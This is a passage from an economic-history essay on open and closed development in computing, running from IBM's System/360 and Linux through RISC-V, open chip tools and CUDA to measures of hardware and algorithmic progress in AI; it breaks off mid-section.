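The company's greatest success of the next decade was mostly a closed project. In 1964 IBM announced System/360, a family of six computers, the fastest about 50 times as powerful as the slowest. IBM's earlier product lines were incompatible with one another, so a customer who outgrew one machine often had to rewrite its programs. All six System/360 models had the same instruction set, so a program for a small one could run on a larger one, given enough memory and suitable equipment. The project cost about $5 billion, compared with IBM's 1964 revenue of about $3.2 billion. By 1970 revenue had risen to about $7.5 billion.

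It is hard to see who else would have paid for this in 1964. A single management could also order separate engineering teams to keep their machines compatible, even when a team could have built a faster machine by departing from the common design. The project was still partly open. IBM published the instruction set, which helped competitors build compatible machines, and gave customers the source code for much of its software.

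The main operating system was late and full of faults, despite central control and a staff of more than 1,000 people at the peak. Fred Brooks, who managed its development, later argued that adding programmers to a late project makes it later, partly because the number of pairs who may need to talk grows roughly with the square of the group's size. Ten people form 45 pairs, and 1,000 form almost half a million. Any open project with thousands of contributors would face the same problem.

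### Personal computers and the Homebrew Computer Club

In January 1975 a magazine cover introduced American hobbyists to the Altair 8800, a computer kit that cost less than $500, according to the Computer History Museum's *The Homebrew Computer Club*. On 5 March a group of them met in a garage in Menlo Park, California, and founded the Homebrew Computer Club. The club met every two weeks and published 21 issues of a newsletter. After meetings, members traded parts, circuit diagrams and software, according to the podcast *The History of Computing* (2020). Steve Wozniak designed the first two Apple computers to show to the club and was proud of how few chips they used.

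In *Episodes of Collective Invention*, Peter Meyer treats early American steelmaking and personal computers from 1975 to 1985 as cases of collective invention. In his account, a new invention or a change in the law prompts people to experiment, and they share results through a social network whose members go on to form an industry. If the new firms keep their research secret, the network disappears. Meyer models the process as a search for better designs and finds that the model has to include hobbyists and consultants as well as profit-seeking firms.

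A simplified model of search shows why hobbyists matter. Suppose each trial produces a design whose quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the searcher can always return to the best design so far. If that design has quality x, another trial improves on it by (1 − x)²/2 on average. A firm whose trials cost 0.02 each stops once x reaches 0.8. A hobbyist whose enjoyment of the work lowers the net cost to 0.005 continues until x reaches 0.9. If the hobbyist publishes the design, the firm gets an improvement it would not have paid to find.

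The computer clubs' contribution has no measure comparable to the Cornish engines' duty. The Computer History Museum notes that computers were exotic and expensive before 1975, and that by 1985 anyone with a few thousand dollars could own one. Much of that change came from cheaper microprocessors and memory chips, which commercial manufacturers designed largely in private. The clubs helped people learn what to do with the chips and gave inventors like Wozniak an expert audience.

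Homebrew's fame also gives a misleading picture of the period, according to *The Hobby Computer Culture* (2025), a history of the movement. Dozens of other clubs existed. The most ambitious, the Southern California Computer Society, gained about 8,000 members across its chapters and planned a royalty-free library of programs. It then fell out with its magazine's publisher, lost thousands of dollars members had pooled for equipment to a fraudulent vendor, and disappeared in 1978. Other clubs lasted longer but became less important as commercial software improved and shops took over helping buyers.

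Sharing software caused conflict with people who wanted to sell it. In 1976 Bill Gates, whose company had written a version of the BASIC programming language for the Altair computer, complained in an open letter to hobbyists that fewer than a tenth of Altair owners had paid for it. He argued that nobody could afford to write good software if so few users paid. Some hobbyists wrote free alternatives in response. Both approaches produced usable software, but the companies that sold it came to dominate the market.

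### Unix, GNU and Linux

Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie began developing the Unix operating system at AT&T's Bell Labs in 1969. In 1973 its developers rewrote most of it in C, a language Ritchie had designed, which made it much easier to move to other machines. An antitrust settlement kept AT&T out of the software business, so it licensed Unix and its source code cheaply to universities, whose programmers fixed and extended it.

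In the early 1980s AT&T began to sell Unix commercially. Computer makers developed their own versions, which Nuvolari says split the users and frustrated attempts to write programs that would run on every version. No one could enforce compatibility across Unix as IBM had across System/360.

In 1983 Richard Stallman, a programmer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, announced a free replacement for the Unix operating system, called GNU. Volunteers and staff worked from a public list of missing parts, and by about 1990 they had most of a system, including a text editor and a compiler. They still lacked a working kernel, the central program that shares out a computer's processor, memory and devices. Their own kernel, the Hurd, was repeatedly delayed.

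Linus Torvalds, a student in Helsinki, announced a small kernel he had written in 1991 and asked for help. He soon adopted GNU's General Public License, and users combined his kernel, Linux, with GNU's programs to get a complete system. When he released version 1.0 in 1994, Linux could compete with commercial versions of Unix in stability.

Linux and the Hurd were both free software kernels with the same aim, so the licence can't explain why only Linux succeeded. The programmer Eric Raymond argued that a community can improve a program in public but can hardly start one that way, because contributors first need something that runs. Torvalds gave them a crude kernel that worked on an ordinary PC, whereas the Hurd had a more ambitious design that took years to get working. Luck helped too. Torvalds later said that Linux would probably never have happened if a free PC version of the University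 of California's Unix had been available when he started.

As Linux grew, Torvalds could not review every change himself, and by the late 1990s developers were complaining that he lost their patches. Part of the solution was to delegate. Today a developer emails a proposed change to a public mailing list and to the maintainer of the relevant part of the kernel, such as a file system or the drivers for a family of network cards. Other developers comment, and the author often revises the change several times. Maintainers collect the changes they accept and pass them up to Torvalds, sometimes through more senior maintainers. He merges them over about two weeks, and developers then test and fix the kernel for roughly seven more weeks before each release.

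This arrangement reduces the communication problem that Brooks described. If 2,000 developers all had to coordinate with one another, they would form about 2 million pairs. In 100 groups of 20, they form only 19,000 pairs, plus 100 links from the groups to Torvalds. Dividing the work this way succeeds only if people can change one part without breaking the others. Langlois and Garzarelli (2008), in *Of Hackers and Hairdressers*, use this modularity to explain how open projects divide their labour. The Linux kernel is well suited to such a division because much of it consists of drivers for particular devices.

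The other part of the solution was better version control, software that records and combines changes. In 2002 Torvalds adopted BitKeeper, a proprietary system whose owner let kernel developers use it for free. In 2005 the owner withdrew the offer after a dispute, a clear case of hold-up, and Torvalds wrote a replacement called Git within weeks. Git gives every developer a full copy of the project's history. To combine two people's work, it finds the last version they had in common and compares both new versions with it. Git can usually keep both people's changes automatically if they edited different lines, but a person has to choose if they changed the same lines in different ways.

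Each Linux kernel release in 2025 contained more than 10,000 changes from roughly 2,000 developers, most of whom contributed as part of their jobs. In 2017 the Linux Foundation counted more than 15,000 contributors from over 1,400 companies since 2005, and found that developers known to be unpaid had written only about 8% of recent changes. So Linux is now mainly a way for firms to share the cost of a common component, which makes it more like the Cornish mines than the hobby clubs.

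By November 2017, all 500 machines on the TOP500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers ran Linux. Linux servers are harder to count because nobody has to register a free copy, but in 2019 a Microsoft engineer reported that Linux had overtaken Windows on the company's cloud service. These figures measure adoption, which depends on price as well as quality. A supercomputer builder can install Linux on thousands of processors without paying for each copy, and can alter it to suit unusual hardware. Both are benefits of openness, but they don't show that openness sped up development.

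### Choosing cases by their success

Writers remember Homebrew because Apple came out of it and Linux because it runs so many computers. Campbell-Kelly (2014), in *The Shaping of the Personal Computer*, warns that much of the journalism on the personal computer's origins is bad history. Even a careful account of famous successes cannot show how often sharing works. Measuring that would require identifying open and closed projects when they began and following both groups, including the projects that failed. The Southern California club, the Manchester association and the Hurd show that open projects also fail, but they are not enough to estimate how often.

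Sharing in Cornwall also began after a broad patent had expired, so some of the later gains may have been improvements that the patent had held back. Hornblower, for instance, had his two-cylinder engine in 1781. This backlog cannot be the whole explanation, because engineers were free to use those ideas from 1800 but duty did not take off until after 1811. Before 1800, the patent blocked other engineers, but the prospect of royalties may have helped to pay for Watt's own work, which raised duty to almost three times Smeaton's figure. That was a larger proportional gain than the Cornish engineers made between 1821 and 1844, though they started from a much better engine.

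Sharing has often been temporary. American steelmakers using the Bessemer process, which blows air through molten iron, exchanged know-how within a patent pool that outsiders had to pay to join. Between 1867 and 1877 the price of steel rails, less the cost of the raw iron, fell by 78%. Bessen and Nuvolari found that in steel, as in power weaving, most of the free sharing stopped once the new technology dominated its market. The steel firms then merged, eventually forming U.S. Steel.

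Such endings may mean that sharing matters most while a technology is young. But closed firms publish little about their progress, so the later gains may be harder to see.

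## Open hardware designs: chips, instruction sets and data centres

Programmers can test a change to their code within minutes at almost no cost. Chip designers can simulate a design, but eventually they have to pay a factory to make it and wait months to find out whether it works. If the chip has a fault that software cannot work around, they pay again. AI chips often reach production two years after the design work, according to Meta's *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026), and by then the models they have to run may have changed substantially.

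Much of the cost of making a chip is fixed. A factory builds chips in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer, and for each layer it shines light through a mask that carries that layer's pattern. A set of masks costs the same whether the factory makes ten chips with it or ten million. Factories also restrict access to the details of their processes, which designers need to draw a layout that will work. Someone who downloads a published chip design may therefore be unable to manufacture it, or may have to redraw it for a different factory.

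### Scalable rules and shared wafers

In the 1970s chip companies rarely made prototypes for outsiders. Each production line also had its own layout rules, such as how narrow a wire could be and how close it could run to the next. The rules for one process often filled 40 pages or more, as Lynn Conway recalls in *Reminiscences of the VLSI Revolution* (2012). From 1976 Conway's group at PARC, Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, and Carver Mead's group at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) looked for design methods simple enough for computer designers with little training in chip physics.

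In 1977 Conway rewrote the rules as ratios instead of lengths. The unit, λ (lambda), was roughly half the smallest size at which a process could reliably make all its features. In a 1979 production run, λ was 2.5 microns (thousandths of a millimetre). Wires in two of the chip's layers had to be at least 2λ wide, or 5 microns, and metal wires at least 3λ, or 7.5 microns. If a later process reduced λ to 1 micron, the same drawing would produce wires 2 and 3 microns wide. The full set of rules filled two pages.

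Designers who followed these rules gave up some density, because they could not make every feature as small as a particular factory allowed. Conway reasoned that, with chips shrinking so fast, it was better to finish sooner and move to the next process than to spend months packing a layout tightly. Because a layout was no longer tied to one factory, people could also share libraries of tested circuits that stayed useful for years.

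Students still needed a way to get their chips made. Researchers at Caltech had found that one mask could hold many designs. The factory processes the wafer as usual and cuts it up, and each designer receives the pieces with their own circuit.

In 1979 PARC used this method on a large scale in a run called MPC79. As Conway recounts in *The MPC Adventures* (1982), about a dozen universities sent in designs over the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet. PARC's staff fitted 82 projects by 124 designers onto two sets of masks. Outside companies made the masks and wafers, and the finished chips went out 29 days after the deadline for designs. Each project cost a few hundred dollars, whereas a prototype normally cost $15,000 to $20,000 and took three or four months.

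A rough, illustrative calculation gives a similar figure. If each mask set and its wafers cost $20,000, two sets cost $40,000, or about $490 for each of the 82 projects. A research group with $20,000 could afford about 41 trials instead of one. This leaves out packaging and PARC staff time.

The production runs also tested the design methods. Conway taught a course on them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1978, and her students' chips revealed errors in the methods and gaps in the draft textbook. She could correct both before other universities used the book. About 12 universities taught such courses in 1979–80, and more than 80 did a year later.

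In 1981 the University of Southern California began offering shared runs as a regular service, MOSIS, with money from DARPA, the American defence research agency. MOSIS made 12,201 projects during the 1980s, according to a DARPA report cited in *MOSIS in the 1980s* (rdv live from tokyo, 2025). By its own count, it made more than 60,000 in its first four decades (MOSIS 2.0, *About Us*). These projects included early versions of the MIPS and SPARC processors. In July 2026 MOSIS signed an agreement with the chip maker GlobalFoundries that lets customers move from a shared run to full production (James, *MOSIS Partners With GlobalFoundries, Extending 40-Year Prototyping Legacy*, 2026).

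Most of these figures come from people who ran the projects, and a count of designs doesn't show how good they were. Even so, costs fell greatly and quickly, mostly because designs shared masks. A new electron-beam machine for making masks also saved time. Manufacturing was not open. Hewlett-Packard made the wafers for MPC79 without having to publish its process, because designers needed to know little more about it than λ.

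### RISC-V: an open instruction set

An instruction set gives each of a processor's operations a binary code. In RISC-V, the code for adding two numbers is 32 bits long. Seventeen bits identify the operation. The other fifteen, in three groups of five, identify which of the processor's 32 storage slots hold the two numbers and which receives the answer. A program compiled for one instruction set won't run directly on a processor built for another, so the owner of a popular instruction set has a strong position. Arm charges chip makers for licences, and few companies besides Intel and AMD may make x86 processors.

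Krste Asanović and two students at the University of California, Berkeley, began RISC-V in 2010. Other universities showed little interest at first because they wanted to teach what industry was using, according to RISC-V International's *RISC-V Annual Report 2025* (2026). Companies began adopting RISC-V in about 2014. RISC-V International, a non-profit association based in Switzerland, now maintains the standard.

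Anyone may build a RISC-V processor without paying a fee for the instruction set, but only the specification is open. Two firms can run the same programs on different circuits, and each may keep its circuits secret. Companies also have to check that a processor core gives the right result in every case, which was so much work that in the late 2010s many licensed cores that a supplier had already tested. SiFive, which RISC-V's inventors founded to make custom chips, switched to selling such cores.

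Meta's first AI chip combined open and closed parts. Meta licensed the chip's RISC-V cores from another company, Andes, according to SemiAnalysis' *Meta Custom Silicon*. The chip also had separate circuits for multiplying matrices, which accounts for most of the arithmetic in AI. StorageReview's *Meta's MTIA Roadmap* notes that Meta's newer chips, made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, also pair RISC-V cores with matrix engines.

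Besides saving the fee, firms can alter the processor. Nvidia shipped more than a billion RISC-V cores in 2024, usually 10 to 40 per chip, for tasks such as power management and security, according to RISC-V International's *How NVIDIA Shipped One Billion RISC-V Cores In 2024* (2025). Its engineers added a non-standard way of dividing up memory, which only Nvidia uses, that made older software 50% faster. They contributed another addition, useful for security, to the common standard, and other companies have adopted it. However, the cores that do a GPU's main calculations use Nvidia's own instruction set, according to RISC-V International's *Nvidia to ship a billion of RISC-V cores in 2024* (2024). The number of cores therefore greatly overstates RISC-V's share of AI computing.

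Meta's chips are better evidence that RISC-V has a place in AI calculation. By March 2026 Meta had deployed hundreds of thousands of them, largely to rank and recommend content. According to The Next Platform's *Meta Buys Rivos To Accelerate Compute Engine Engineering*, Meta claimed that one version cut the total cost of some of this work by 44% compared with Nvidia's hardware. Any saving isn't due to RISC-V alone, because Meta tailored the whole chip to its own models. Meta also continued to spend billions on other companies' chips, as Bloomberg reported in *Meta Preparing to Deploy Four New Homegrown Chips to Handle AI* (2026).

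Asanović wrote in the annual report that almost every new AI accelerator project he had seen was using RISC-V. He is one of RISC-V's inventors, so the projects he sees are probably not representative. Peddie also finds, in *RISC-V becomes AI hardware's open foundation*, that RISC-V is moving from control tasks into AI calculation, though it is not replacing GPUs.

The freedom to alter RISC-V can also make chips incompatible. At the start of 2026 it had no standard matrix instructions. Companies used their own, and RISC-V International was considering three approaches to a standard. Software written for one company's matrix instructions won't run on another company's chips, much as programs for one version of Unix often failed on others. To limit the problem for general-purpose processors, the association has defined RVA23, a fixed set of features that software can rely on. Frans Sijstermans,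 a vice-president at Nvidia, said that without RVA23 his company would not have considered making its CUDA software work with RISC-V processors.

RISC-V servers are at an earlier stage. In August 2026 SiFive introduced one with 32 cores (Lilly, *SiFive Drives RISC-V Into The Data Center With BigSky Server Platform*, 2026). It is meant for developers who want to adapt their software to RISC-V, according to Li's *SiFive BigSky brings RISC-V into data centers* (2026). A month later SiFive and AMD ran an AI model on it, but AMD's graphics processors did the model's calculations (ServerNews, *SiFive и AMD займутся оптимизацией ROCm для RISC-V*, 2026).

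A few projects publish the circuits as well. Two of them, OpenTitan and Caliptra, are security components that check a machine's software as it starts up. Google, Microsoft and AMD have backed Caliptra. A better start-up check than their rivals' would probably win them few customers, and they all benefit if outside experts can inspect the design for flaws. Google has also released Coral, a small AI processor for low-power devices, and the chip maker Synaptics has built it into a product.

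### Open chip-design tools

A designer needs layout software and a process design kit to turn a circuit into something a factory can make. The kit contains the factory's layout rules and models of how its transistors behave. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens sell most of the professional software, and factories normally give their kits only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement.

In 2020 Google and the American chip maker SkyWater published a design kit for a 130-nanometre process. With the kit and open source layout software such as OpenROAD, which DARPA funded, anyone could design a chip for a real factory without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Google also paid for shared production runs, which the company Efabless organised, on condition that the designers published their work. Efabless later sold places on other runs for about $10,000. Tiny Tapeout, an educational project,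 split these places into hundreds of small tiles that hobbyists could afford.

Efabless closed in March 2025 after it failed to raise more money, while some customers' designs were still in production. The design kit and tools were public, so others could continue the work. Tiny Tapeout moved to a process at IHP, a German research institute, and a new company, ChipFoundry, restarted shared runs at SkyWater. But the open licences could not help customers whose chips were stuck in the factory, and further runs still needed funding.

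These tools are also far from the leading edge. Chip makers first used 130-nanometre processes in about 2001, and the manufacturers of leading AI chips keep the design kits for their newest processes confidential.

### The Open Compute Project

Racks and power supplies are easier to share than chips because many firms can build them from a drawing. In 2011 Facebook, now Meta, published the designs of the servers, power supplies, racks and cooling in its new data centre in Prineville, Oregon. It founded the Open Compute Project so that other companies could use the designs and add to them. The designs left out unnecessary parts, converted electricity fewer times on its way to the chips, and used outside air for cooling.

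Facebook reported that the Prineville site used 38% less energy than its existing data centres for the same work and cost 24% less. In 2014 it put its savings over three years at $1.2 billion. These are the company's own figures, and they mainly measure the benefit of better engineering, which Facebook could have had without publishing its designs. Google had run very efficient data centres for years while keeping most of its designs secret, and it joined the project only in 2016. Publication should help by letting several large buyers order the same rack, so that suppliers can make it in greater volume and have to compete on price.

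AI has made this equipment harder to build, because AI chips use so much power in so little space. Current equals power divided by voltage, so a rack that draws 250 kilowatts at 50 volts needs 5,000 amperes. At 800 volts, it would need about 313 amperes. Because the heat lost in a conductor rises with the square of the current, a conductor of the same size would then lose 1/256 as much heat.

Google, Meta and Microsoft developed a shared design, Mt Diablo, that supplies power at plus and minus 400 volts, a difference of 800 volts. It can support racks of up to one megawatt and use parts already made for electric cars, according to Converge Digest's *Google pushes 1 MW AI rack power architecture and liquid cooling blueprint*. Google also said in 2025 that it would contribute Deschutes, its unit for pumping coolant to the racks, to the Open Compute Project. By April 2026 the project had approved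 a wider rack for AI equipment and requirements for energy storage and for linking AI chips with Ethernet, according to AAP's *Delivering an Open Data Center Ecosystem for AI*.

In October 2026 Nvidia contributed the rack and compute-tray designs for Vera Rubin, its latest generation of AI hardware. Mitchell's *Nvidia backs open standards for AI factory builds* (2026) describes a rack of up to 250 kilowatts, with a liquid-cooled 5,000-ampere power bar and cooling pipes that connect automatically when a tray slides in. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Meta also issued a draft specification for the power, cooling and layout of whole data centres. A separate specification from Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia requires large AI sites to stay connected during disturbances on the electricity grid and return to nearly full load in under two seconds, according to 凤凰网's *OCP峰会：英伟达开放Vera Rubin架构助力全球AI工厂*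 (2026).

Nvidia opened the design of those racks but not the chips in them. As with Intel and Linux, it gave away a complement to the product it sells. If more manufacturers can build racks for its GPUs, racks become cheaper and customers can install the GPUs sooner. The shared designs also help Nvidia's competitors. Meta builds its own AI chips into systems that follow Open Compute standards, and three successive generations fit the same rack, so Meta can replace the chips without redesigning the rest of the system.

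### Closed chips and CUDA

The hardware behind AI's rapid growth has been mostly closed. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose from about $15 billion in its 2023 financial year to about $115 billion two years later. Nvidia keeps its chip designs secret, and TSMC, which manufactures the chips, keeps its most advanced processes secret too. The TPU, Google's main alternative to Nvidia's chips, is also proprietary. Anyone who argues that openness is necessary for fast progress has to explain these cases.

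Nvidia controls both its chips and CUDA, the software it has offered since 2007 that lets programmers use a graphics processor for general calculation. When Nvidia adds a feature to a chip, its engineers can have the compiler and mathematical libraries ready to use it, and chip sales pay for the work. IBM had a similar advantage with System/360. An open chip project could in principle coordinate hardware and software too, but none has had comparable revenue, so it is hard to tell how much of Nvidia's lead comes from secrecy and how much from money.

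CUDA also benefited from other people's open work. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky and two colleagues won an image-recognition contest with a neural network trained on two Nvidia gaming cards, and Krizhevsky released the CUDA code. Researchers then wrote many free AI programs that ran well only on Nvidia's chips, and each gave buyers another reason to choose Nvidia. Nvidia built its CUDA compiler on LLVM, an open source compiler framework.

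This created a risk of hold-up. A company with thousands of programs written for CUDA would have to rewrite or translate them before switching to another chip, which weakened its position in price negotiations with Nvidia. CUDA's licence also forbids users to reverse-engineer its compiled output to translate it for other companies' chips.

### How Triton reduces dependence on CUDA

AI frameworks such as PyTorch pass their heavy arithmetic to kernels, which here are small programs that run on the graphics processor. Few people can write kernels well in CUDA, because the programmer has to specify what each of thousands of parallel threads does and often has to manage by hand which data sit in the chip's small, fast memory.

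Triton, which OpenAI released in 2021, is an open source language and compiler for writing kernels. The programmer describes operations on whole blocks of numbers, and the compiler divides each block among threads and schedules the movement of data. To add two lists of a million numbers in blocks of 1,024, Triton runs 977 copies of the kernel, one per block. The last block has only 576 numbers, so the programmer adds a condition that makes the kernel ignore the empty places. OpenAI reported that a matrix-multiplication kernel of fewer than 25 lines could match the speed of Nvidia's own library.

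Most AI researchers never write a kernel, but many use Triton indirectly. Since 2023, PyTorch has been able to compile models automatically into Triton kernels for graphics processors (GPUs). A chip maker that writes a Triton compiler for its own hardware can then run many existing models without their developers having to change them. AMD has done this, and Meta built the kernel compiler for its own chips partly on Triton. Meta says it can deploy the same production models on GPUs and its own chips without rewriting the models.

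Getting a model to run on another chip is easier than getting it to run fast. Meta added extensions to Triton for kernels where speed matters most, and a kernel that uses them is no longer fully portable. In 2024 engineers at IBM and Meta ran two language models with Triton kernels alone. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the models generated text at 76% to 78% of the speed they reached with mostly CUDA kernels. Specialists still write directly for a particular chip when they want the highest speed. Also in 2024, the developers of FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for language models, rewrote it around features of the H100. The new version reached 75% of the chip's theoretical maximum speed, compared with 35% for the previous version.

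Triton also relies on Nvidia's software to run kernels on Nvidia's chips. It translates a kernel into an intermediate code that Nvidia defines, and Nvidia's closed tools turn that code into machine instructions. Triton mainly makes it easier to leave Nvidia or add another supplier.

The largest AI companies could switch chips even without open compilers, because they can pay engineers to rewrite their most important kernels. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy AMD chips that will draw up to six gigawatts, and Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of Google's TPUs, which have their own compiler. Open compilers probably matter more to smaller companies and university groups, which would otherwise have to use whichever chip already runs their code.

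## How cumulative progress in computing and AI is measured

Most long-run measures of computing cover a whole industry, so Nvidia's secret circuits and Conway's published layout rules count towards the same trend. They show how fast computing has improved, but it is harder to work out why.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling about every year. In 1975 he forecast a doubling every two years, which became the usual version of Moore's law. If the doubling time is T years, a chip that starts with N₀ transistors (tiny switches) has, after t years,

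N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, had about 2,300 transistors. Nvidia's Blackwell chip of 2024 has 208 billion, about 90 million times as many. That is 26.4 doublings in 53 years, or one every two years. Blackwell joins two pieces of silicon, and counting only one gives a doubling time of 2.1 years.

More transistors don't always mean proportionally more useful work, so *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) measures calculation itself, starting with arithmetic done by hand. Nordhaus estimated that performance had improved by a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion, or 41 to 46 doublings, depending on the standard used. Progress sped up sharply around the Second World War, well before the first integrated circuit, so Moore's law covers only the later part of a longer rise.

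Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer, proposed in 1936 that costs fall with experience. His law is

c = c₁ · x^(−b)

where c₁ is the cost of the first unit, x is the number of units made so far and b sets the speed of learning. If b is 0.32, each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−0.32), or about 0.80, so the cost falls by 20%. If the first unit costs $100, the second costs $80, the fourth $64 and the thousandth about $11.

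Moore's law predicts progress from time and Wright's law predicts it from cumulative output, but their predictions often agree. If cumulative output doubles every year, an exponent b of 0.32 in Wright's law means that costs fall by 20% a year. The predictions differ only when output stops growing exponentially. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy et al., 2013) tested both laws on 62 technologies by fitting them to the earlier years of each record and forecasting the later ones. Wright's law forecast best, but Moore's was nearly as accurate because production of most of these technologies did grow exponentially.

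Researchers can also use Wright's law to study sharing, because a firm may learn from its own output or from everyone's. Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, compared these two sources of learning for memory chips between 1974 and 1992. Costs fell by about 20% per doubling of experience, and a firm learned three times as much from a unit it made itself as from a unit made by another firm.

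Suppose ten firms have each made the same number of chips. By Irwin and Klenow's estimate, each firm benefits from its own experience plus a third of the other nine firms', or four times its own experience alone. With b at 0.32, its costs are 36% lower than if the firms learned nothing from one another, compared with 52% lower if they learned everything. So even competitors that guarded their methods got a large part of the benefit of sharing, which leaves less for deliberate openness to add.

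### The growing effort behind Moore's law

Moore's law tracks how often chip density doubles, but not how much work each doubling takes. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates research effort by dividing the research budgets of chip firms and their equipment suppliers by the wages of skilled workers. It finds that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Each researcher's contribution to growth in density therefore fell by almost 7% a year, even though density kept doubling at a steady rate.

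The 18-fold rise in research effort shows that a fixed team would have made slower and slower percentage progress, but it doesn't rule out compounding. Effort doubled only about four times, while density doubled about 21 times over the same period. This puts r, the percentage gain from 1% more cumulative effort, at about 5 for chips. Few technologies have gained so much from extra research. But growing sales paid for the extra researchers, and these figures don't distinguish what firms learned in their own laboratories from what they learned from universities and published work.

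### Algorithmic efficiency

Progress in AI comes partly from more compute and partly from methods that use it better. Algorithmic efficiency measures the gain from better methods by how much less compute they need to reach the same performance. A method that needs a tenth of the arithmetic operations is ten times as efficient. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), a study led by Anson Ho, compared hundreds of past models and estimated that algorithmic efficiency increased about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

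Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions produced that gain. They started with a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and changed one component at a time, such as the optimizer or its method of tracking word order. They measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same validation loss, which is a model's average error in predicting text it has not trained on.

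Most of the changes saved less than half the compute. Combined, and including the switch from an older type of network called an LSTM to the Transformer, they made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times, so the improvements partly overlapped. The 10% improvements found by each of the ten teams may also overlap. If they did so to a similar degree, sharing them would make each program about 1.9 times as efficient instead of 2.59 times.

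Gundlach and colleagues then added published estimates for improvements they had not tested: better data, better ways of splitting text into pieces, and "mixture of experts" models, which use only part of the network for each word. The total improvement was still only about 76-fold, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

Their explanation is that some inventions save more compute as training runs get larger. They trained LSTMs, modern Transformers and Transformers with older components at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a fairly easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The advantage of modern Transformers over those with older components hardly changed with size.

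The other improvement that grows with scale is in how developers divide a compute budget between model size and training data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models. In 2022 DeepMind researchers working on a model called Chinchilla found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. With 100 times the compute, the OpenAI rule gives a model about 29 times as large and 3.5 times the data, while the DeepMind rule multiplies both by ten. The difference is small in small training runs and grows with scale.

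On the trend that Gundlach and colleagues use, a notable model of 2023 took about 1.3 × 10^22 operations to train, well below the largest runs of that year. Extending the results to that scale gives a total gain of 3,360 times:

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| OpenAI's rule to DeepMind's | 3.7× | 16% |
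| Everything else counted | 2.6× | 12% |

The first row involves a very long extrapolation. The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, while DeepMind's rule suggests a model with about 10 billion, roughly 350 times as many, for 1.3 × 10^22 operations. A small error in the slope would change the result a lot, and LSTMs might have done better if researchers had spent years learning to scale them. The remaining 6.5-fold gap from the earlier estimate is less troubling, because Gundlach and colleagues left data out of the larger total and cite an argument that the 22,000 figure may be about ten times too high.

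### The choice of reference method

When the size of an improvement depends on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the older method used for comparison. Suppose a company trains a mixture-of-experts Transformer each year, using more compute but no new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the models' efficiency compared with an LSTM would grow by about 63% a year, because the Transformer's advantage increases with scale. Compared with an ordinary Transformer, the same models would be twice as efficient every year, so the measured growth rate would be zero.

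Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that AI companies probably avoid most of this problem because they compare each new method with one only a few months old. This counts the Transformer's advantage roughly once, at the model size the company was then training, instead of increasing it every time compute grows. But Davidson is guessing how companies measure progress, and he asks them to publish the data. Outsiders mostly have to use estimates that span a decade, for which the choice of reference matters most.

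### What this means for small contributors

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that developers with the most compute have gained the most from better algorithms. For a tiny training run of 10^16 operations, they estimate a total gain of only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law gives in ten years. A university group that trained small models got much less out of the Transformer than Google did, even though everyone could read the paper that introduced it.

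Small groups may also struggle to discover such methods. In a hypothetical example from Davidson, an improvement saves 10% in a run of 10^20 operations but makes a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. A small team could easily mistake the first result for noise and drop the idea. Public contests that use small models, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, have the same weakness. They are better suited to finding improvements that help equally at every size, which were mostly minor in these experiments.

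Progress by small groups looks greater when improvements in data are included. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a publicly known training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models on different combinations of the two. In runs of up to 10^19 operations, newer data made training 12 times as efficient and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training with only public material became about 44 times as efficient in six years.

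That is the closest of these estimates to a measure of open progress. But Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions, so the result may partly reflect datasets that suit such questions. Large companies also produced some of the public material, so the estimate measures how much the public stock of methods and data improved, regardless of who paid for it.

Counting operations also leaves out some of the most useful shared work. FlashAttention, which a group of mostly Stanford researchers released in 2022, makes models run faster by moving data around the chip less often. It hardly changes the number of operations, so it adds almost nothing to measured algorithmic efficiency.

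### One scale for many benchmarks

Efficiency measures how cheaply a model reaches a given level. To measure how high the best models reach, researchers usually use benchmarks, but a benchmark stops being informative once most models score close to 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solved this by putting models and benchmarks on a single scale. They assumed that the score of model m on benchmark b is

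score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) keeps the result between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

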